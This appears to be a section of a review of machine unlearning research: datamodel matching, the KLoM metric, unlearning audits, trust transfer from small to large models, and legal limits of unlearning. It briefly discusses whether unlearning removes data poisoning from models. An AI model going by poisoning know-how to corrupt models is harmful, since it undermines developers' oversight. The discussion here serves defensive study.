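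### Predicting what retraining would do

An unlearning method that uses the forget set as well as the clean data needs a target for each forgotten record. Gradient ascent increases the loss on all of them, but the right amount varies. A model retrained without Ana's record would be much less confident about it if the record was unusual, but retraining without Ben would change his score very little if he resembles thousands of other borrowers. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. When they ran SCRUB on images, it reached the right loss for different images at different times and then overshot.

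Their solution, *datamodel matching*, uses datamodels to estimate the targets. If βᵢ(x) is the weight of training record i in the datamodel for record x, subtracting the weights of the forgotten records from the current output f(x) predicts the output of a retrained model:

h(x) = f(x) − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the records i in the forget set.

Suppose Ana and Ben ask the bank to delete their records, while Cara's records stay in the data. The output here is the *margin*, which measures how strongly the model favours the correct outcome over the alternative.

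| Record | Current margin | Weight of Ana's record | Weight of Ben's record | Predicted margin after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Cara | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

The bank then fine-tunes the model to reduce the squared differences between its margins and these targets. The differences start at 2.25 for Ana, 0.09 for Ben and 0.09 for Cara, after squaring. Ana's margin has to fall by half and Ben's only slightly, while Cara's should rise. Gradient ascent would push Ana's and Ben's margins down without indicating where to stop. In practice, the bank would fine-tune on the whole forget set and a small sample of the other records.

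To measure success, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the "KL divergence of margins". They produced 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, and sorted each group's margins for a given record into 20 bins. If p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b the share of unlearned models, then

KLoM = Σ p_b · ln(p_b / q_b).

A score of 0 means the two groups match. If the retrained models split evenly between two bins and the unlearned ones split 80 to 20, the score is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Groups that do not overlap score about 12, a maximum set by how the researchers treat empty bins. Unlike some membership tests, KLoM also penalises a method that badly damages the model, since the result would not resemble a retrained one.

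On CIFAR-10 and a 17-class set of animal photographs, datamodel matching came close to full retraining on this measure and clearly beat the older methods, which often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Across nine forget sets from CIFAR-10, datamodel matching had an accuracy of 89.5% to 89.9%, while SCRUB fell as low as 81.6% and gradient ascent fell to 10.9% on one set. Retrained models scored between 88.3% and 88.5%. Since datamodel matching is meant to match those models, its slightly higher accuracy means the match was not exact.

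The computation needed for unlearning depends heavily on whether one counts estimating the datamodels. Without that step, fine-tuning on the true outputs of retrained models took less than 5% of the computation of retraining, and datamodel matching uses the same procedure with predicted outputs. Estimating the datamodels for the main results required training 20,000 models, each on half the data. That is roughly 10,000 full training runs, so a company would have to handle more than 10,000 separate requests before it saved any computation. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which would lower the threshold to a little over 500 requests. TRAK, an attribution method that approximates the effect of retraining, needs about a thousandth of the computation of the 20,000 models. It gave worse results, though still better than the older methods.

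The researchers tested only one deletion request at a time. After many requests, the model may have changed so much that the datamodels need re-estimating, which would weaken the case for treating their estimation as a one-time step. Extending the method to language models would also take a lot of computation, because it needs a datamodel for each possible output and a language model can output any of tens of thousands of tokens.

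### Do the two results conflict?

The two papers' results are compatible despite their titles, because the eight methods in the poisoning study did not include datamodel matching. The papers, both co-authored by Neel, also agree on why the older methods fail. In an experiment with a linear model, Georgiev and colleagues found that less than 0.01% of the change needed for unlearning lay in directions that the remaining data could influence. Unlearning made almost no progress when it matched targets on the remaining data alone, but it was fast when it also matched them on the forget set. The poisoning study's right-angle explanation for why poisons persist is very similar.

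It is still too early to conclude that datamodel matching removes poison. Georgiev and colleagues tested it on clean images, and KLoM compares outputs only on the records someone chooses to check, so it could miss a targeted poison that affects a single image outside those records. Datamodel matching would also exceed the poisoning study's 10% budget many times over if the budget included the compute needed to estimate the datamodels. Running the method on the poisoned CIFAR-10 models would be a natural next experiment.

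### New tests in 2026

Comparison with retrained models can also mislead, as Ribero (2026) explains in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a Google Research post. Two models trained from scratch on the same permitted data can differ noticeably if their training runs used different batch sizes (the number of examples processed at each step). A sensitive test would then wrongly indicate that a safe model had failed to forget.

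The method comes from *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026). Neel, who had joined Google Research by then, is not an author. The audit compares outputs from the unlearned model, a retrained model and the original model, and reports a failure if the unlearned model is closer to the original than to the retrained one. For a given ε, one of the distances it uses, the *hockey-stick divergence*, equals the smallest δ that satisfies the inequality in the formal definition of unlearning.

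The audit correctly passed models that the researchers had retrained safely. Of the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed, while fine-tuning, pruning and selective synaptic dampening failed. The last of these, which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, was also one of the eight methods in the poisoning study. Ribero warns that the team used simplified versions of these methods, so the results are not a reliable ranking. Nachez notes in *Machine unlearning*, a trade-press article, that the researchers have not yet validated the test on large language models.

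Passing this audit is a much weaker standard than (ε, δ)-unlearning. A method that removed only slightly more than half of a record's influence could produce a model closer to the retrained model than to the original, and so pass. The audit also needs a retrained model for comparison, so it is more useful to researchers comparing methods than to a bank that wants to avoid retraining.

A close match with a retrained model can be misleading if the test covers too little. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught language models invented facts and then applied unlearning methods. Some methods matched a retrained model on the facts used in training but failed to remove related facts that the test did not cover. The loss on those related facts was 2.82 nats lower than in a model that had never learned them, which means the unlearned model gave them about 17 times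 the probability. Datamodel matching could have a similar problem, because it fine-tunes on the same forgotten records that KLoM later checks. It also scores well on separate validation images, which is some reassurance, but those images were not chosen to reveal what the model had learned from the forget set.

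## How is the work presented to businesses and regulators?

### Articles for managers

The HBS AI Institute turns some of the lab's papers into short articles for managers, in much the same format. Under "Key Insight" headings, the institute quotes a sentence from the paper, with a page reference, and explains it. A closing section, "Why This Matters", tells business leaders what to take from the research but gives no page references. The institute's own content team is credited with at least two of the articles, so the researchers may not endorse the advice.

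The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Revolutionizing Data Privacy* covers datamodel matching, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a model towards a prediction of what retraining would produce. The article opens with the need to comply with privacy regulations and ends by presenting the method to "C-suite executives" as a way to improve data management and lower computing costs.

The institute writes that datamodel matching gives results comparable to full retraining "at a fraction of the computational cost", but this is true only of the fine-tuning step. The datamodels that Georgiev and colleagues used take so much compute to estimate that a company would need more than 500 separate deletion requests before the method saved any compute over retraining. A company that receives a dozen requests a year would use far less compute by retraining each time.

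The link to compliance is also weak, because the researchers tested no legal standard. They measured how closely the outputs of unlearned models matched those of retrained ones on selected images. The institute lists poisoned data and copyright in generative models among the reasons for unlearning, and writes that the researchers "demonstrate how machine unlearning can address these challenges". But the main experiments removed clean images from image classifiers, so they demonstrated nothing about either problem. The institute also quotes the researchers' own, narrower claim that the method "achieves state-of-the-art performance across a suite of empirical evaluations", which the results support.

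*Unifying AI Attribution*, which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard published under its old name, departs further from the paper it is based on. That paper, by Zhang and colleagues, mainly classifies existing methods for attributing a model's behaviour to input features, training data or internal components. The institute tells business leaders that this framework affects "an organization's bottom line through cost savings and enhanced value". The paper gives little reason to expect savings, since it lists heavy computation as a problem for all three kinds of attribution.

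Some of the optimism comes from the researchers. The institute took the claim that combining the three "enables more targeted and effective regulation" directly from their paper. Its "real-world example", in which a regulator traces bias to features, data and components, is hypothetical and includes no case of a regulator doing this.

The institute does report negative findings when they are a paper's main result. *AI Alignment*, an article for managers from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a study by Aaron Li, Satyapriya Krishna and Lakkaraju of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The article reports that this training improved the models' performance on ethics tests by 31% on average, but increased stereotypical bias by 150% and privacy leakage by 12%, and reduced truthfulness by 25%.

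Even here the institute is more confident than the researchers. The researchers tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and wrote that they "expect similar trends in larger models". The institute writes that the research "indicated" that the problems are not limited to smaller models. The researchers also wrote that their proposed method for finding harmful training examples "could potentially mitigate" the problem. The institute adds that companies might use the method without losing performance or alignment with human preferences, a benefit the quoted sentence does not mention.

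### Can a small model make a large one trustworthy?

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is harder to summarise for managers because its result depends on which kind of trustworthiness they care about. The study tested whether a large language model becomes fairer, more robust or more private when a smaller model with those properties labels its training data. Collin Burns and colleagues had already found that a large model trained on a small model's labels often does the task better than the small model.

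The training has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model, with 14 million parameters, on examples with correct labels.
2. The small model labels a second set of examples.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large model, with 410 million parameters, on the second set and its imperfect labels.

In the third step, they tried two versions of the loss. If f(x) is the large model's prediction for example x and w(x) is the small model's label, the general form is

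loss = (1 − α) · ℓ(f(x), w(x)) + α · ℓ(f(x), f̂(x)),

where ℓ measures disagreement and f̂(x) is the large model's own prediction turned into a definite answer. With α = 0, the large model learns only to copy the labels. A larger α rewards it for being confident even when it disagrees with them.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured fairness, two kinds of robustness, and privacy. To measure fairness, they compared how often a model predicted from census records that men and women earned over $50,000. They tested robustness to unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English, with an existing sentiment test, and robustness to deliberate manipulation with text altered to cause mistakes. To measure privacy, they fine-tuned models on emails from the energy company Enron, gave each model the opening of an email, and measured how much of the real continuation it reproduced.

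The researchers could train a model directly for each property, for instance by penalising any link between sex and predicted income, or by using differential privacy on the emails. They compared training neither model this way, only the small one, and both. They counted a result as a success only if the large model was more trustworthy than the small one and a large model trained on correct labels did better still.

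| Which models had training for the property? | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Altered text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small model only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The large model can improve even when the answer is "no". When only the small model had fairness training, the large model also became fairer than before, but it did not overtake the small one. On altered text, the large model again improved without overtaking the small one, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. On unfamiliar styles, the large model overtook the small one, by 75% to 72%.

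The bottom row is weak evidence that trustworthiness passes from one model to the other, even though its result looks the best. The large model was trained for the property directly, and none of the three set-ups gave that training to the large model alone, so the improvement might have occurred even with labels from an ordinary small model. The success on altered text also disappeared from this row when the researchers used a small model with 70 million parameters.

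The privacy results were much worse. The table below shows how much of the emails' continuations the models reproduced, using the version of the loss that only copies the labels:

| Which models had privacy training? | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 45% |
| Small model only | 14% | 44% |
| Both | 14% | 26% |

Large models generally memorise more, and the small model's privacy training protected only its own training data. Suppose a bank uses differential privacy to train a small model on one group of customers' letters, then trains a large model on that model's output and a second group's letters. The first group stays protected, because anything computed from a differentially private result is equally private with respect to the original data. To protect the second group, the bank would have to train the large model privately too, and in this experiment the large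 model still leaked nearly twice as much as the small one.

Privacy was very unlikely to pass the researchers' test, because even their benchmark large model, trained on correct labels, was no more private than the small model. The result still matters to a company choosing between the two models because it shows that a private small model does not make its larger successor private.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Insights* page lists the version for managers under the headline "Teaching Trust: How Small AI Models Can Make Larger Systems More Reliable". The headline reasonably describes some of the robustness results but omits the privacy result, which the researchers state in their abstract.

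The researchers' own descriptions of the work have become more positive. The 2025 preprint's abstract offered insights into the "potential and limitations" of the approach. By the time they presented *Generalizing Trust* at an ICML workshop on small-scale research, they were calling it a "practical pathway" to more trustworthy systems. The version published at the ACL conference (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) kept that phrase and the exception for privacy. "Practical" is a strong word for the preprint's experiments, in which the largest model had a billion parameters.

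### Unlearning and the law

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives regulators a much more cautious account of unlearning than the institute's article gives executives. Neel is one of the paper's 37 authors, according to the conference record. The others include legal scholars and researchers at several AI companies, so the paper does not specifically represent the lab's position.

The paper distinguishes two goals that are often both called unlearning. *Removal* eliminates the effect of particular training data on a model's parameters. *Suppression* stops a model, or the system around it, from producing certain content, for example with a filter that blocks some answers. By these definitions, the lab's method of unlearning through the prompt is suppression, because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

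Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do. The first is that suppression cannot replace removal. If a law requires a company to delete a customer's data from a model, hiding the data with a filter would probably not comply. The company may even have to keep the data so that the filter can recognise it. Sometimes, though, the law requires suppression. In a 2019 case on the right to be forgotten, the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, without necessarily deleting the underlying information.

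Removing training data also does not guarantee that a model will stop generating similar content. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Retraining a model without Disney's own pictures would therefore not be enough to prevent it from copying Disney's characters.

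The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose a company retrains a model without Ana's medical records, and someone then enters her age and address in a prompt. The model may still reveal something private about her by inferring her health from what it learned about similar people.

Controlling a model's outputs also does not control how people use them. A chemist who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule might ask about one ordinary reaction and get the missing step. The answer would be harmless to almost anyone else, so nobody could identify the danger by looking at the model alone.

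Removal and suppression can both affect more than their targets. A filter strict enough to stop every copy of Spider-Man would probably also block lawful parodies and other superheroes in red and blue. Removing everything that could help someone work out the formula for a toxic molecule might require removing high-school chemistry.

Better algorithms would solve only some of these problems. Even retraining from scratch would not stop CommonCanvas from drawing Mickey Mouse or the chemist from finding the missing step. Companies would also still have to decide what to delete. If a man asks a company to remove his pictures from a training set, it has to decide whether that includes family photographs and pictures where he appears in the background.

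The paper also bears on the lab's work on data attribution. Cooper and colleagues call one possible defense against claims of copying "tempting but incorrect". An AI company accused of copying an artist's picture might retrain its model without the picture, or predict the result with a datamodel, and argue that the output would have been similar anyway. But other images derived from the picture may remain in the data, and two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs. A datamodel that averages over many runs would reduce the effect of this variation, but not the effect of the derived images.

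Cooper and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than expect perfect results. They also want researchers to test each method against the specific law it is supposed to satisfy. For methods that only approximate retraining, they leave policymakers to decide whether the approximation is good enough. Datamodel matching is one such method, so an executive could not rely on it to comply with deletion law until a regulator or court had accepted it.

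### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Lakkaraju's work with Alex Oesterling, Usha Bhalla and Suresh Venkatasubramanian supplies technical detail that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights needed. For each of the Blueprint's principles, Oesterling and colleagues describe methods a company could use, what it should report, and what researchers still do not know how to do.

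The recommended reporting duties are specific enough to check. A company that uses differential privacy should publish its ε. One that offers to unlearn people's data should name the method and state whether it is exact or approximate. One that claims its system is fair should report its results on suitable fairness measures and name the groups it tried to protect.

Turning a principle into a test still involves choices that the principle does not settle. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a company filling four managerial posts from equal numbers of applicants in four age groups. Under *demographic parity*, which compares selection rates, the company should hire one person from each group. But if half of the qualified applicants belong to one group, *equality of opportunity* would require it to hire two from that group. They also point out that two lending models can be equally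 accurate overall but give different results for the same applicant, and they call the choice between such models an open question.

The Blueprint was never binding. Oesterling and colleagues also cite a presidential executive order on AI that built on it, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that the government has since rescinded the order. The recommendations from Oesterling and colleagues are therefore voluntary to the extent that they rest on the Blueprint, though companies can use the same methods to meet other rules.

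A broader objection is that duties of this kind leave out the most serious risks from highly capable AI. In their section on safety, Oesterling and colleagues discuss deepfakes, misinformation, false answers and deliberate attacks on a model's inputs. They ask developers of generative models to report risks to society from malicious users, but do not mention biological or chemical weapons, or systems that escape human control. The rescinded order did cover models that could help non-experts make such weapons. Cooper and colleagues find similar concerns in the EU's AI Act, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. (Neel is not an author of the Blueprint paper, so its choice of risks is no guide to his views.)

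This objection is weak for a bank's lending model, which can treat applicants unfairly or leak their data but cannot help anyone build a weapon. It is much stronger for general-purpose models, because a developer could publish its ε, fairness results and unlearning method without finding out whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Duties about such risks can also be concrete. The version of OpenAI's framework that Cooper and colleagues quote counts a model as high-risk if it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training who want to create a chemical or biological threat. Testing for this would mean comparing what people can do with and without the model, because the danger depends partly on what the user already knows, as the example of the chemist shows.
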